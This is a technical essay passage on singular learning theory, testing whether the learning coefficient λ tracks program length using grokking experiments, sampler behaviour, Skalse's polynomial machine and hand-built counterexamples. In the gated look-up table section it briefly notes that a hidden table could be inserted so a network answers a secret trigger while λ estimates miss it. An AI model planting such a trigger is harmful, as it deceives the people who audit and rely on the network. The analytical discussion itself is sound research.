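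Both cases concern a learner that averages over all weights, not a single network trained by gradient descent. In the discussion by Lucius and colleagues, one participant argues that each is "basically a completely different learning algorithm" from the other, because gradient descent searches locally.

### Simple neural programs

In *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, Chatterjee and Sudijono (2025) turn a program into a network with a short description and assume a learner that always picks the network with the shortest description, so they do not need to show that the network occupies a large region of weights.

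The programs resemble a small part of Python. Variables hold non-negative integers or yes-or-no values. A program can add, subtract and compare integers, multiply them by a constant, choose between two values, and repeat a block of statements in a loop. To multiply two variables, it uses a loop of additions. To test whether n is prime, the program multiplies every pair of numbers from 2 to n and checks whether any product equals n.

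Each variable becomes one unit of a ReLU network, and each statement becomes a few layers. For example, to test whether an integer x equals c, the network computes

ReLU(x − c + 1) + ReLU(x − c − 1) − 2 · ReLU(x − c)

This is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 when x = c, 2 + 0 − 2 = 0 when x = c + 1, and 0 for every other integer x.

Loops are harder to build because a feedforward network can't go back to an earlier layer. Let B be the largest value that any variable reaches. The network contains B + 1 identical copies of the loop body's layers in sequence. Before each copy, it saves the current values and checks whether the loop should still be running. If the loop should have ended, the network restores the saved values after that copy, so the extra copies have no effect.

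The copies make the network enormous but barely lengthen its description, because one can write the layers once, along with the number of times they repeat. Chatterjee and Sudijono prove that for a program with L statements and V variables, the description has length at most of order L³V² ln B.

The guarantee follows by counting. There are at most exponentially many networks with descriptions of length s or less. A network that is wrong on a fraction ε of inputs fits n independent examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. Once n is well above s/ε, it is unlikely that any bad network with such a short description fits them all. The network with the shortest description that does fit therefore has an expected error rate on new inputs of at most the order of

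L³V² ln B / n

Unlike Bushnaq's theorem, this one requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the examples. Chatterjee and Sudijono also extend the approach to data with some wrong labels, where the learner does worse.

For prime numbers up to N, L and V are fixed, so the error rate is at most on the order of (ln N)/n. But the constant factor is large. Written out in full, the program has about 10 statements and 10 variables, so L³V² is around 100,000. B is at least N² because the program multiplies numbers up to N. If the unstated constant is 1, the bound requires about 280 million examples to guarantee an error rate of 1% for numbers up to a million, even though there are only a million numbers to test.

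The bound becomes informative for much larger numbers. About one in 230 numbers of up to 100 digits is prime, so always answering "not prime" is wrong about that often. By the same estimate, the learner is sure to have a lower error rate than this after about 11 billion examples, a tiny fraction of all such numbers.

Finding the network with the shortest description is difficult, and so is building it. The prime test has three nested loops. For numbers up to 100, B is at least 10,000, so the network contains about a trillion copies of the innermost statement.

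These copies are also why the theorem gives no lower bound on prior mass. A description can specify one copy and a repeat count, but when each layer's weights are drawn independently, the draw must produce the right weights for every copy. The copies also count separately towards λ, like any repeated operation in a fully connected network. In a looped network, such as Musat's transformer, all repetitions share the same weights, so a random draw must produce the right weights only once.

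## Do networks that learn a rule have lower coefficients than networks that memorise?

Theorems about volumes don't establish how λ ranks the networks people train, so researchers have estimated λ for networks whose algorithms they understand. Most of this work uses addition modulo a prime p. The network receives two whole numbers a and b, both less than p, and must output the remainder of a + b after division by p. For p = 113, the correct output for 70 and 60 is 17.

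The two obvious programs for this task, a table of answers and the rule itself, have very different lengths. For p = 113, the full table has 12,769 entries of about 6.8 bits each, or 87,000 bits, though about half the entries would be enough because a + b = b + a. On a machine that runs Python, the rule takes nine characters, `(a+b)%113`, or 72 bits. For p = 1,009, the table grows to about 10 million bits and the rule grows by one character.

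### Grokking and the Fourier algorithm

In 2022, researchers at OpenAI reported that small networks often learn such tasks in two stages, a pattern they called grokking. The network soon answers all its training examples correctly but does badly on other pairs. Much later, after more training with no apparent improvement, it fairly suddenly gets the other pairs right.

Other researchers then took trained networks apart and found that they had learned to add angles. The method, often called the Fourier algorithm, starts with a frequency k, which is a whole number, and works as follows:

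1. Turn a into a point on a circle at the angle 2πka/p, with the cosine and sine of the angle as coordinates. Do the same for b.
2. Combine the coordinates with the identity cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and its counterpart for the sine. This gives the point for a + b. Sums above p need no special treatment, because adding p to a number turns the angle by k full circles.
3. For each possible answer c, compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p). It equals 1 if c is right and is smaller otherwise.
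4. Add up the results for several frequencies and choose the c with the highest total.

With a single frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. With p = 113 and k = 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.9985. If the network also uses k = 15, the right answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer scores 1.83, so the margin is more than 100 times as wide.

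Networks combine the angles in different ways, which some researchers have described as separate algorithms. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that they are all versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders when divided by several other numbers.

### Addition tables and random tables

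In *Investigating the Learning Coefficient of Modular Addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) trained networks of the same kind on tables for addition modulo p and on tables for random commutative operations, where (a, b) and (b, a) share an arbitrary answer. No rule predicts the missing entries of a random table, so a network can only memorise the entries it sees. Panickssery and Vaintrob then estimated λ for the trained networks using Lau and colleagues' sampling method.

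For addition, the estimates grew almost exactly in proportion to p. The slope was about twice the theoretical value for a network with a single Fourier circuit (the part of the network that handles one frequency). Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that a network of this kind may need at least two circuits to reach a low loss. When they repeated the experiment with networks of three sizes, λ rose only slightly with size, although the largest network had more than three times as many weights as the smallest.

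For random tables, the estimates grew roughly as p². Up to p = 25, they matched the number of training examples, apart from a constant offset. The tables went up to p = 40, but the quadratic pattern broke down above 25, probably because the networks were too small to memorise such large tables accurately. Panickssery and Vaintrob therefore trust the range from 5 to 25 most. At the same network size, λ was clearly higher for memorising than for addition, but the addition results overlap with the trusted range only between 23 and 25, so the direct comparison has less support than the two curves suggest.

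The comparison is also between different tasks. Since λ depends on the data, a lower λ for addition doesn't show that a network that learns the rule has a lower λ than one that memorises the same addition table.

The linear growth of λ with p is a problem for the idea that λ stands in for program length. Going from p = 53 to p = 113 more than doubles λ but adds only one character to the program. This happens because the network receives each number as a separate input with its own weights. The inputs don't encode that 5 comes after 4, so training must place every number on the circle individually. A program can generate all these positions from the formula 2πka/p, but in the network each position depends on weights that would increase the loss if they changed on their own, so each position adds to λ.

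The number of circuits seems to matter much less. For the largest prime, different runs produced between four and seven circuits, but their estimates of λ agreed to within about 10%. Panickssery and Vaintrob compare this to a point where several surfaces of good solutions cross. The exponent at the crossing can be the same as on each surface alone, as with w₁²w₂² in the first section. They add that this picture is too simple, because a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than one would expect from multiplying the losses of its parts.

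### Formulas for quadratic networks

*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) derives formulas for λ in a network with one hidden layer of squaring units. Each unit adds a weight for a to a weight for b, squares the sum, and sends the result to p outputs. It has p weights for the values of a, p for the values of b, and p outgoing weights. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights by t and dividing its outgoing weights by t² doesn't change the network's output, so each unit has 3p − 1 constrained directions.

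If there are K hidden units with no special relations between them, and K isn't too large, the formula is

λ = ½K(3p − 1)

Cullen and colleagues use this as a reference value for the generalising solution. It explains why the coefficient grows with p, and their estimates for trained networks did rise linearly with p.

For the memorising solution, they assume that the incoming weights have hardly moved from their random starting values and that only the outgoing weights have adapted. Then λ lies between ½p(2p − 1) and ½pK. Their main experiment had p = 53 and K = 1,024, which gives these values:

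| Solution | Formula | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising, incoming weights frozen | ½p(2p − 1) to ½pK | 2,783 to 27,136 |
| Generalising, 1,024 distinct units | ½K(3p − 1) | 80,896 |
| Generalising, 100 distinct units | ½ · 100 · (3p − 1) | 7,900 |

With all units distinct, λ for the generalising solution is about three times the upper limit for the memorising one. Cullen and colleagues set out to show the opposite. Much of the difference comes from counting both layers of weights for the generalising solution and only one layer for the memorising solution.

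Cullen and colleagues allow for a generalising network that effectively uses fewer distinct units, as in the last row. Its λ would be below the upper limit for memorising if it used fewer than about 343 units, a third of the total. But this calculation leaves out any increase in λ from keeping the other units silent, which usually constrains some of their weights.

The value of 80,896 is too high for this task. The complete addition table for p = 53 has 53² pairs, and the network gives 53 outputs for each, making 148,877 output values. At a smooth solution, λ is at most half that number, or about 74,400. The formula exceeds this limit because it also counts features of the quadratic function that don't affect the output for any possible input, such as how the network would respond to two different values of a at once.

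The formulas explain well why λ grows with p, but they don't show that learning the rule lowers λ. The evidence for that comes from estimates of λ made during training.

### Before, during and after the transition

Cullen and colleagues trained their network on 40% of the pairs and estimated λ at regular intervals, using 100 random starts. The network quickly learned the training examples, but its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply only much later. In between, the estimate of λ rose to a peak and began to fall. It kept falling after the network had generalised, then levelled off. They saw similar curves for other primes, network widths, learning rates and amounts of weight decay.

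Panickssery and Vaintrob had earlier found that their estimates of the coefficient during training closely followed the loss on unseen pairs, even though they used only the training data to calculate the estimates.

These curves compare two stages of the same network on the same task, which removes the main weakness of the comparison with random tables. They fit the idea that training moves from a memorising solution to a more degenerate one that follows the rule, but they don't show that the difference in λ causes the move. Cullen and colleagues point out that in Watanabe's formula a low λ becomes more of an advantage as the number of examples grows, whereas in grokking the number of examples is fixed and only training time increases. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) also cautions that a sudden, delayed improvement doesn't by itself identify the kind of transition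 behind it.

*Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (Lakkapragada, 2025) tested whether free energy predicts when a network groks. Lakkapragada trained 500 networks with p = 53 and estimated λ before and after the transition in the 168 that grokked. His hypothesis came from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends exponentially on its activation energy. The relationship between the change in free energy and the time to grok had the expected sign, but the fit was weak. In a second experiment, on the small network that forms polygons, the sign depended on how he identified the transitions.

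### What the sampler measures

Cullen and colleagues also estimated λ for one trained network many times, changing only the sampler's settings. The estimates varied by orders of magnitude.

Suppose the loss rises as ½hw² along some direction, where h is the curvature. With its localising term ½γw², the sampler draws w from a bell curve with variance 1/(nβh + γ), so this direction contributes

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

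to the estimate. The true contribution is ½ for any positive h. The estimate comes close to that only if nβh is much larger than γ.

Cullen and colleagues used nβ = 30 and γ = 5. With these settings, a direction with curvature h = 10 contributes 98% of its true value, one with h = 1/6 contributes half, and one with h = 0.001 contributes 0.6%. For directions as flat as the last, increasing γ tenfold cuts the contribution to about a tenth. The estimate therefore counts directions, but weakly curved ones add little to it, and the sampler's settings determine which curvatures count as weak.

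For the same reason, the estimates can't be checked against the values in the table above. An estimate of 27,136 with nβ = 30 would require the average loss to rise by about 900 during sampling, but a network that outputs zero for everything has a squared error of only 1 per example. Cullen and colleagues therefore keep the settings fixed and compare only trends and relative values.

Lakkapragada tested the estimator on simpler models. For linear networks with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the estimates followed the theoretical curve as the rank increased but were about 13% to 14% too low. A polynomial of degree d is a regular model with d + 1 coefficients, so λ should be (d + 1)/2. For polynomials of degree up to 1,000, the estimates were below this value. He suggests that the true λ is also lower because the inputs come from a limited interval, on which different coefficients could give the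 same function.

That can't be the explanation, because two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval. More likely, the high powers have almost no effect on the loss. If x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x¹⁰⁰ by 1 raises the mean squared error by about 3 × 10⁻⁶³. This coefficient still counts fully towards λ, but no practical sampler could detect its effect.

### Weight decay and unfinished training

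Weight decay, the penalty on large weights, could produce some of the fall in the estimates by itself. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, trained networks in 384 configurations and found that doubling the weight decay cut the time to generalisation by a factor of about 1.6. Doubling the amount of data cut it by a factor of four, and doubling the width by a factor of only 1.2. The overall size of the weights fell steadily during the transition.

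Smaller weights usually mean weaker curvature. In the quadratic network, halving all of a unit's weights reduces the output's sensitivity to each weight to a quarter, and so reduces the curvature to about a sixteenth. The unit can then stop contributing to the estimate of λ long before its weights reach zero. Part of the fall in λ may therefore come from shrinking weights rather than a change of algorithm.

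Shrinking weights don't explain everything. Cullen and colleagues also tracked the sum of the curvatures in all directions. This sum peaked and fell with λ during the transition, but after the network generalised, the sum began to rise while λ kept falling. The two can diverge because a very stiff direction can add any amount to the sum but at most ½ to λ. So the network was probably becoming stiffer in a few directions and looser in many others.

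Studying a task in which networks memorise last would help. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) describes how networks trained with some wrong labels tend to learn the consistent pattern first and fit the wrong labels later. If λ reflects memorisation, its estimate should rise late in training on such a task, even though weight decay acts throughout.

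λ is defined only at a local minimum, but a network partway through training usually isn't at one. The sampler can move to weights with a lower loss, which makes the estimate too low or even negative. Panickssery and Vaintrob reduced this problem by measuring the direction of steepest descent at the start and preventing the sampler from moving along it. They say that estimates made away from a minimum have no exact theoretical meaning and are more sensitive to the settings than estimates made at one.

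A commenter under their post objected more specifically that the curve for λ shows no clear change when the loss on unseen pairs, after rising over the first five checkpoints, falls sharply. The estimate does start to rise faster, but the commenter thought the falling training loss could explain that. The objection is weaker against Cullen and colleagues' curves, because there the estimate falls after training accuracy has stopped changing.

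### The coefficient at a given precision

When λ peaks just before generalisation, the network may contain partly formed Fourier circuits as well as memorising circuits, and both would constrain weights. The peak may therefore not be the coefficient of a purely memorising solution either. To deal with such mixtures, Vaintrob has proposed a learning coefficient that depends on the level of precision.

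He starts from the probability that a randomly chosen program or setting of the weights performs a task with an error of at most ε. Minus the logarithm of this probability measures complexity in bits, and it rises as ε gets smaller. The learning coefficient at precision ε is the rate at which it rises, or the number of extra bits needed to halve the error. Bushnaq and colleagues use essentially the same slope for a finite tolerance. As ε goes to zero, the coefficient becomes the ordinary λ.

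Vaintrob uses this slope to describe networks as collections of circuits. Each circuit has a complexity and reduces the error by some factor. If circuits provide independent evidence about the answer, the factors multiply and the complexities add. The best way to reach a given error is then to start with the most efficient circuits, those that reduce error the most per bit of complexity.

For example, suppose a Fourier circuit takes 100 bits and halves the error 20 times, while a circuit that memorises a few examples takes 60 bits and halves the error four times. The Fourier circuit uses 5 bits per halving and the memorising circuit uses 15. Down to an error of about one in a million, the Fourier circuit is enough and the coefficient is 5. Below that, the network also needs the memorising circuit, and the coefficient rises to 15. So we can get very different coefficients by measuring the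 same network at two levels of precision.

Vaintrob stresses that training doesn't follow this order. In modular addition, networks often learn most of the inefficient memorising circuits first and then learn all the Fourier circuits at about the same time. He thinks training favours small circuits, even when larger ones would be more efficient.

This picture gives a reason to doubt that λ measures program length at all. Program length corresponds to the total number of bits, whereas λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve the error again. A circuit that uses 1,000 bits and halves the error 200 times has a coefficient of 5, the same as the 100-bit circuit in the example. This may also help explain why networks with four and seven Fourier circuits had similar estimates of λ. If all the circuits are equally efficient, adding more of them increases the total number of bits but not the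 number of bits per halving.

### Program length or weights in use?

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking*, tried to measure program length more directly. They trained a 48-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 97. To estimate the complexity of its weights, they sorted each layer's weights into four equal groups by size, cut the resulting grid into 4 × 4 blocks, and looked up how often small Turing machines produce each block. Blocks that many machines produce count as simple. The total complexity fell sharply during the transition. Shrinking all the weights in a layer by the same factor would not have caused this drop, because the groups depend only on the order of the weights within the layer. By the end, bypassing the attention heads in the middle third of the layers hardly affected accuracy.

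This is reasonable evidence that the weights become more regular when the network learns the rule. But it concerns the weights, which can be far more complex than the function they compute, and Zhang and colleagues did not estimate λ for the transformer. They instead used a simplified model with a p × p grid of weights, one for each pair of frequencies. Memorising uses the whole grid and gives λ ≈ p²/2, or about 4,700 for p = 97, while the Fourier algorithm uses only the diagonal and gives p/2, or about 49.

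In this model, λ is exactly proportional to description length, but only because of how Zhang and colleagues define the two quantities. They set λ to half the number of non-zero weights, and description length to the number of non-zero weights times a fixed number of bits. Training also explicitly penalises non-zero weights. The result therefore can't show that λ and program length are correlated in ordinary networks.

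In most of these experiments, the memorising network has both a longer program and more constrained weights, so a higher λ is what either account would predict. The two accounts differ when the size of the problem or the network changes:

| Change | Shortest program for the function | Estimated λ |
|---|---|---|
| Larger p, addition | Longer by a digit at most | Rises in proportion to p |
| Larger p, random table | Rises slightly faster than p² | Rises roughly as p² |
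| Wider network, same p | No change | Rises in proportion to width (Cullen and colleagues) or slightly (Panickssery and Vaintrob) |

For addition, λ behaves like a count of the weights in use. Because λ grows with width, Cullen and colleagues conclude that a wide network spreads the same function over more units instead of leaving the extra units idle. The memorising results are less decisive, because for a random table the number of entries and the length of the program grow at nearly the same rate.

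Lakkapragada also reports a reversed ranking in a footnote, without giving data. On a task with sine waves, a wide ReLU network that memorised had a lower estimated λ than a linear model built from sines and cosines, which generalised. A low estimate alone is therefore not a reliable sign that a network has learned a rule. The ranking could still hold within one architecture, since these two models had different architectures.

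The evidence therefore indicates that, with the architecture, p and the sampler's settings fixed, networks that have learned modular addition tend to have lower estimates of λ than networks that memorise. These experiments do not show that λ ranks rules by program length, because they compare only one rule with memorisation.

A better test would vary the program's length while keeping the number of altered answers about the same. For p = 113, one could add 1 to the answer whenever a and b are equal. This changes 113 entries of the table and lengthens the Python program by seven characters, or 56 bits. Changing 113 entries at random would add about 1,700 bits. If λ tracks program length, networks that learn the random changes should have clearly higher coefficients than networks that learn the regular ones.

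## When do degeneracy and program length disagree?

A very degenerate solution can compute a function that has no short program, and a function with a short program can have no degenerate solution. Examples of both are easy to build by hand, and we can calculate λ exactly in most of them. Murfet (2024) argues in *Simple versus Short* that the simplicity bias of Bayesian statistics is not just a bias towards short descriptions. He agrees that using fewer parameters helps, but considers the true measure of simplicity "more exotic". Redundant code that corrects errors, discussed earlier, is one reason simplicity and shortness differ. The examples below are more basic, and some need only a linear layer.

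### Building a function into the parametrisation

In the first section, writing the slope of a line as w³ instead of w lowered λ at w = 0 from 1/2 to 1/6. Writing it as wᵏ for any odd k gives λ = 1/(2k). The degenerate slope doesn't have to be zero. If we write the slope as c + wᵏ, where c is a fixed constant, the degenerate function becomes y = cx, and c can have a million random digits.

We can do the same to a whole matrix. Take a linear layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, and set each entry of its matrix to Cᵢⱼ + wᵢⱼ⁹, where C is a matrix of random 16-bit numbers. The layer can still compute every linear map. If the inputs vary in every direction, each entry that differs from Cᵢⱼ adds 1/2 to λ, and each entry that equals Cᵢⱼ adds only 1/18. The identity map therefore has λ close to 500,000 despite its one-line program, while the map C has λ of about 55,600 even though its shortest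 program is about 16 million bits long.

This refutes the claim that low coefficients mean short programs, and in this layer it also refutes the claim that coefficients and program lengths rank solutions in the same order. But the 16 million bits are still there, because someone wrote them into the architecture. The coding argument allows for this, because its constant includes the length of a description of the architecture. The universal machine with a built-in table that Murfet and Troiani describe works the same way.

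Changing the parametrisation in this way amounts to changing the prior over slopes. If w is uniform between −1 and 1, w⁹ is within 0.001 of zero about 46% of the time, compared with 0.1% for w. The new prior has infinite density at the favoured value, which is why it can change λ, whereas widening an ordinary prior can't.

Nobody would train the layer with C built in, but low-rank adaptation, a common way of adapting language models, is similar. Engineers freeze a trained matrix W and learn only a correction BA, where B has a few columns and A has a few rows. With 1,000 inputs, 1,000 outputs and eight columns in B, the formula for linear networks gives λ = 3,992 when the correction is zero. W may contain a million numbers with no short description, but λ is the same whatever they are, so a low λ in such a model is evidence only about the correction.

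Powers of a single weight also occur in recurrent networks. A linear unit that multiplies its state by w at each of k steps computes wᵏx, so λ = 1/(2k) at w = 0. The favoured function is the zero function, which does have a short program.

### Skalse's polynomial machine

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Skalse attacks a particular explanation of why neural networks do well on new data. According to this explanation, a Bayesian learner ends up at solutions with low λ, those solutions compute simple functions, and simple functions generalise. Skalse accepts that low λ wins in the limit of infinite data, but denies that anything in the theory connects low λ with simple functions. His counterexample is a model with 15 parameters that can compute any polynomial of degree four or less:

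f(x) = θ₁x⁴ + θ₂θ₃x³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅

The training data consist of the single point (1, 1), which the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit. Skalse considers f(x) = 1 the simplest of these. But to compute it, the last five parameters must multiply to 1, whereas x⁴ requires only θ₁ = 1 and leaves the other 14 parameters largely free to vary around zero. He concludes that x⁴ has the lowest λ, and that the machine will be biased towards complicated functions over simple ones.

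The conclusion about λ is wrong as it stands. A single training point only requires the five coefficients to sum to 1, which is one constraint, so λ = 1/2 for all five functions. If the inputs vary enough to determine every coefficient, λ is 5/2 for all five. Requiring a product to equal a given number is one constraint, whether that number is 1 or 0.

The slip seems to come from how Skalse counts dimensions where valleys cross. He writes that the effective dimension is lower by two at a point where two one-dimensional valleys meet, but in the example w₁²w₂², the crossing leaves λ unchanged and raises only the multiplicity m. Skalse himself gives a case in which a crossing has even less effect. With the loss min(|x|, |y|), the low-loss region is a cross with arms of constant width, so a random walk spends little time near the centre.

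The machine does favour x⁴, but only through m and the constant in the volume law. The fourth column below compares how often random parameters between −2 and 2 bring all five coefficients within 0.01 of the right values:

| Function | λ, varied inputs | m | Share of parameter space, relative to f(x) = 1 | λ with powers instead of products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 11 | 51 | 0.89 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 10 | 10 | 1.23 |
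| x² | 5/2 | 9 | 3.7 | 1.29 |
| x | 5/2 | 8 | 1.8 | 1.32 |
| 1 | 5/2 | 7 | 1 | 1.34 |

The last column shows a repaired version of the example, with coefficients θ₁, θ₂³, θ₃⁵, θ₄⁷ and θ₅⁹. It still contains every polynomial of degree four or less, and x⁴ now has the lowest λ of the five. With a million examples, the difference in λ alone favours x⁴ over the constant function by a factor of about 460.

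Skalse's general point therefore still holds. In the first published version of the essay, the machine's parameters were in the opposite order. A commenter pointed out that this machine favoured the constant function, and Skalse then reversed the order. Both versions of the machine contain the same polynomials and satisfy the same assumptions, but they favour opposite ends of the list.

The repaired machine refutes the claim that λ and program length rank solutions alike, at least for an architecture that nobody would train. It is weaker evidence against the claim that low λ means a short program, because x⁴ has a short program too. Skalse suggests scaling the example up to 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points. Even then, making another coefficient non-zero would never lower λ, so low λ would favour polynomials with few terms. These have fairly short programs, apart from the digits of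 their coefficients. However, the terms that raise λ least are the highest powers, which are rarely a sensible guess about the world.

### The replies to Skalse

In the comments under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet agreed that one can set up a model in which a function like x² has a lower λ than the zero function. He saw no contradiction in this, because λ was never meant to measure the complexity of a function apart from a model.

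Murfet then separated two questions about generalisation. The first is how a model with more parameters than data points can generalise at all, and the second is why neural networks, out of all such models, actually do. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering the first, although it remains uncertain whether results about infinite data and Bayesian learners apply to real training. He doesn't think the theory answers the second, and Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

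Murfet still sees progress on the second question. By Watanabe's theorems, the average loss on new data of weights drawn from the posterior is about

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the solution and ν, the singular fluctuation, depends on how much predictions vary across the posterior. The second question then becomes why neural networks have low values of all three on natural data. Skalse accepts this reduction but would rather study the map from weights to functions directly, since that map and the prior together determine which functions a Bayesian learner prefers. He says that the theory "abstracts away from" both. That seems too strong for λ, which changes when the map does, as his own example was meant to show. What the theory lacks is a reason why the map in a neural network should favour simple functions.

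Skalse's alternative explanation is that the functions with the most weight settings are simple, and that training behaves roughly like sampling from all the settings that fit the data. One commenter objected that this leaves the same gap, because it doesn't explain why neural networks have fewer blind spots (simple functions that get almost no prior mass). The coding argument only limits the prior mass of complex functions, and it does so under any map with a short description, including polynomial fitting. Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that Skalse's alternative itself investigates singular models, so it could count as part of singular learning theory, and that one could study how it relates to λ.

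Another commenter called the polynomial machine pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere. We can multiply θ₂ and divide θ₃ by the same factor at any non-zero setting, whatever polynomial the machine computes. The ten independent rescalings of this kind leave five of the 15 directions constrained, which is why λ is 5/2 throughout.

Some symmetries of neural networks appear only at certain solutions. The commenter's example is a ReLU network with one input, whose graph is a line with bends. When two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them vanishes, and its position can move as far as the next bend without changing the function. The commenter concludes that "simpler functions have more local degeneracies". This holds if simple means having few bends, but not if it means having a short program. In a network with one hidden layer, a zigzag with 100 evenly spaced bends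 constrains as many weights as a line with 100 bends in random places, even though the zigzag has a much shorter program.

The same commenter compared choosing a model to choosing a universal machine. K changes by at most a constant when the machine changes, and the commenter conjectured that some rescaling of λ might be similarly stable from one model to another. Skalse answered that the conjecture as written is trivially true, because λ has a minimum and a maximum within each model. A stronger version, in which any two models must rank functions alike, is false because the repaired polynomial machine and its mirror image rank the same functions in opposite orders.

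Skalse conceded to this commenter that his example was "artificial and cherry-picked". He also wrote, in a separate exchange with Liam Carroll, that low λ "almost certainly is correlated with simplicity" in neural networks. Carroll, who wrote one of the introductory posts that Skalse criticised, expected a reasonable correlation between λ and Kolmogorov complexity in practice, and gave the example of a posterior that prefers a subnetwork with one unit to a network with two. This is an instance of the counting argument for idle units, so it supports a link between λ and the number of units in use. Neither offered measurements of program length.

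Skalse and a commenter also discussed what such a correlation would explain. The commenter argued that if a network of width three generated the data, a network of width four would have a spare unit and hence a low λ at its best solutions. Skalse asked whether this simply assumes that the inductive bias of neural networks matches the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. Skalse considered the two assumptions equivalent if networks are biased towards functions that smaller networks can compute, a claim he thought was not hard to justify.

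### A look-up table behind a closed gate

An ordinary ReLU network can also have a low λ without a short program. Suppose it receives ten bits, x₁ to x₁₀, and an eleventh bit s that is always 0 in the training data. Part of the network computes something simple, such as whether more than five of the ten bits are ones. We now add a table with one new unit for each of the 1,024 patterns a = (a₁, …, a₁₀). The unit for pattern a computes

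ReLU(s + Σᵢ(2aᵢ − 1)xᵢ − |a| − ½)

where |a| is the number of ones in a. The sum over i reaches |a| only when x equals a, and otherwise it is at least 1 lower. The unit therefore outputs ½ when s = 1 and x = a, and 0 in every other case. Its outgoing weight can hold any number we like, so the 1,024 units together can store a table of random 16-bit answers.

As long as s is 0, the input to each of these units is −½ or lower, so the units stay off when the weights change slightly. By Aoyagi's result on units that never fire, we can delete them before computing λ, so the table adds nothing to λ. But for most choices of its entries, the table adds about 16,000 bits to the shortest program that computes the function on all inputs.

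We can also turn any table into any other by moving the outgoing weights, without changing the training loss along the way. Every possible table therefore lies in the same flat region. Few tables have short programs, so nearly all networks in this very degenerate region compute functions with long programs. Because K(f) covers all inputs by definition, this refutes the claim that low coefficients mean short programs.

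The network's behaviour on the training distribution still has a short program, and the same flat region contains a network whose table is all zeros. The argument from volume to description length implies only that some function that is hard to tell apart from f on the data has a short description. Murfet and Troiani make the dependence on inputs explicit by writing λ([M], q) for a machine M and an input distribution q. They allow only finitely many inputs, but these can include every string up to a very large length.

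If inputs with s = 1 occur, however rarely, each table entry becomes a constraint and the table adds 1,024/2 = 512 to λ, although a learner needs enough data to include those inputs. The disagreement therefore comes from comparing λ on some inputs with K on all of them. The appropriate comparison depends on the purpose. Predicting what a network will do in new situations requires the program for all inputs, which λ on the old data can't supply.

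Training on this data couldn't produce such a table, because a unit that never fires gets no gradient. With weight decay, the table's outgoing weights would shrink. Without it, they would keep their random starting values, which are enough to make the full function complex. Earlier training on other data could have produced a meaningful table, or someone could have inserted one to make the network respond to a secret trigger. An estimate of λ on ordinary inputs would then miss the table.

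Programs can also contain unused parts. In the discussion of *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, one participant points out that any dead code that fits in a short program would also fit in a longer one, so its effects cancel when we compare the two. Similarly, if two solutions have equal room for a closed table, both gain the same freedom from it, and it doesn't affect which has the lower λ.

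### The identity map in a dense layer

A dense linear layer, y = Wx, with N inputs, N outputs and no biases has N² weights. If the inputs vary in every direction, different matrices always compute different functions, so the model is regular and every solution has λ = N²/2. With N = 1,000, the identity map and a matrix of random 16-bit numbers both have λ = 500,000, but the program for the identity only has to return its input, while the program for the random matrix has to list 16 million bits.

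A program for the identity doesn't need to list the matrix's 999,000 zeros. The layer has to learn each of those zeros from data, and each one adds 1/2 to λ. Adding linear layers of the same width doesn't lower λ, because the formula for linear networks gives λ = N²/2 for a full-rank map at any depth.

The weaker version of the claim that short programs have low coefficients requires only that each simple function have at least one degenerate solution. Even this version fails in linear regression with several outputs, which is hardly a contrived model. The identity is a simple function, but its only solution there isn't degenerate. The ranking claim also fails, because every solution has the same λ, however long its program is.

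A Bayesian learner needs more data because of this. In a regular model, λ and ν are both half the number of parameters, so Watanabe's formula gives an excess loss of about 1,000,000/n on new examples for either matrix, which falls to one nat after about a million examples. A learner that looked for the shortest program consistent with the data could guess the identity matrix after one or two examples.

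Many modern networks avoid the problem by adding the input of each block to its output. Such a residual block computes

x + B · ReLU(Ax + b)

where A and B are matrices and b is a vector of biases. If the inputs are bounded and the biases are negative enough, no unit fires and the block returns x. Small changes to the weights make no difference, so λ = 0. The identity is thus the cheapest possible function in one standard architecture and as expensive as a random matrix in another. The difference is N²/2, which grows with the size of the layer. Switching universal machines, by contrast, changes K by at most a fixed number of bits.

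### A convolution with and without shared weights

Suppose 1,000 inputs form a ring, and each output is the same combination of one input and its two neighbours:

yᵢ = a·xᵢ₋₁ + b·xᵢ + c·xᵢ₊₁

This operation is a circular convolution. At 16 bits per number, a program needs 48 bits for a, b and c, plus a short rule for applying them around the ring. The function has one solution in each of the three kinds of layer below, and all three models are regular if the inputs vary in every direction:

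| Layer | Weights | λ | λ log₂ n for n = 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 10 million bits |
| Three inputs per output, separate weights | 3,000 | 1,500 | 30,000 bits |
| Convolutional | 3 | 3/2 | 30 bits |

Moving from the first row to the second removes 997,000 weights that would have to be zero. Moving from the second to the third replaces 1,000 copies of each number with one. A program makes both savings automatically, but an engineer has to build them into a network's architecture.

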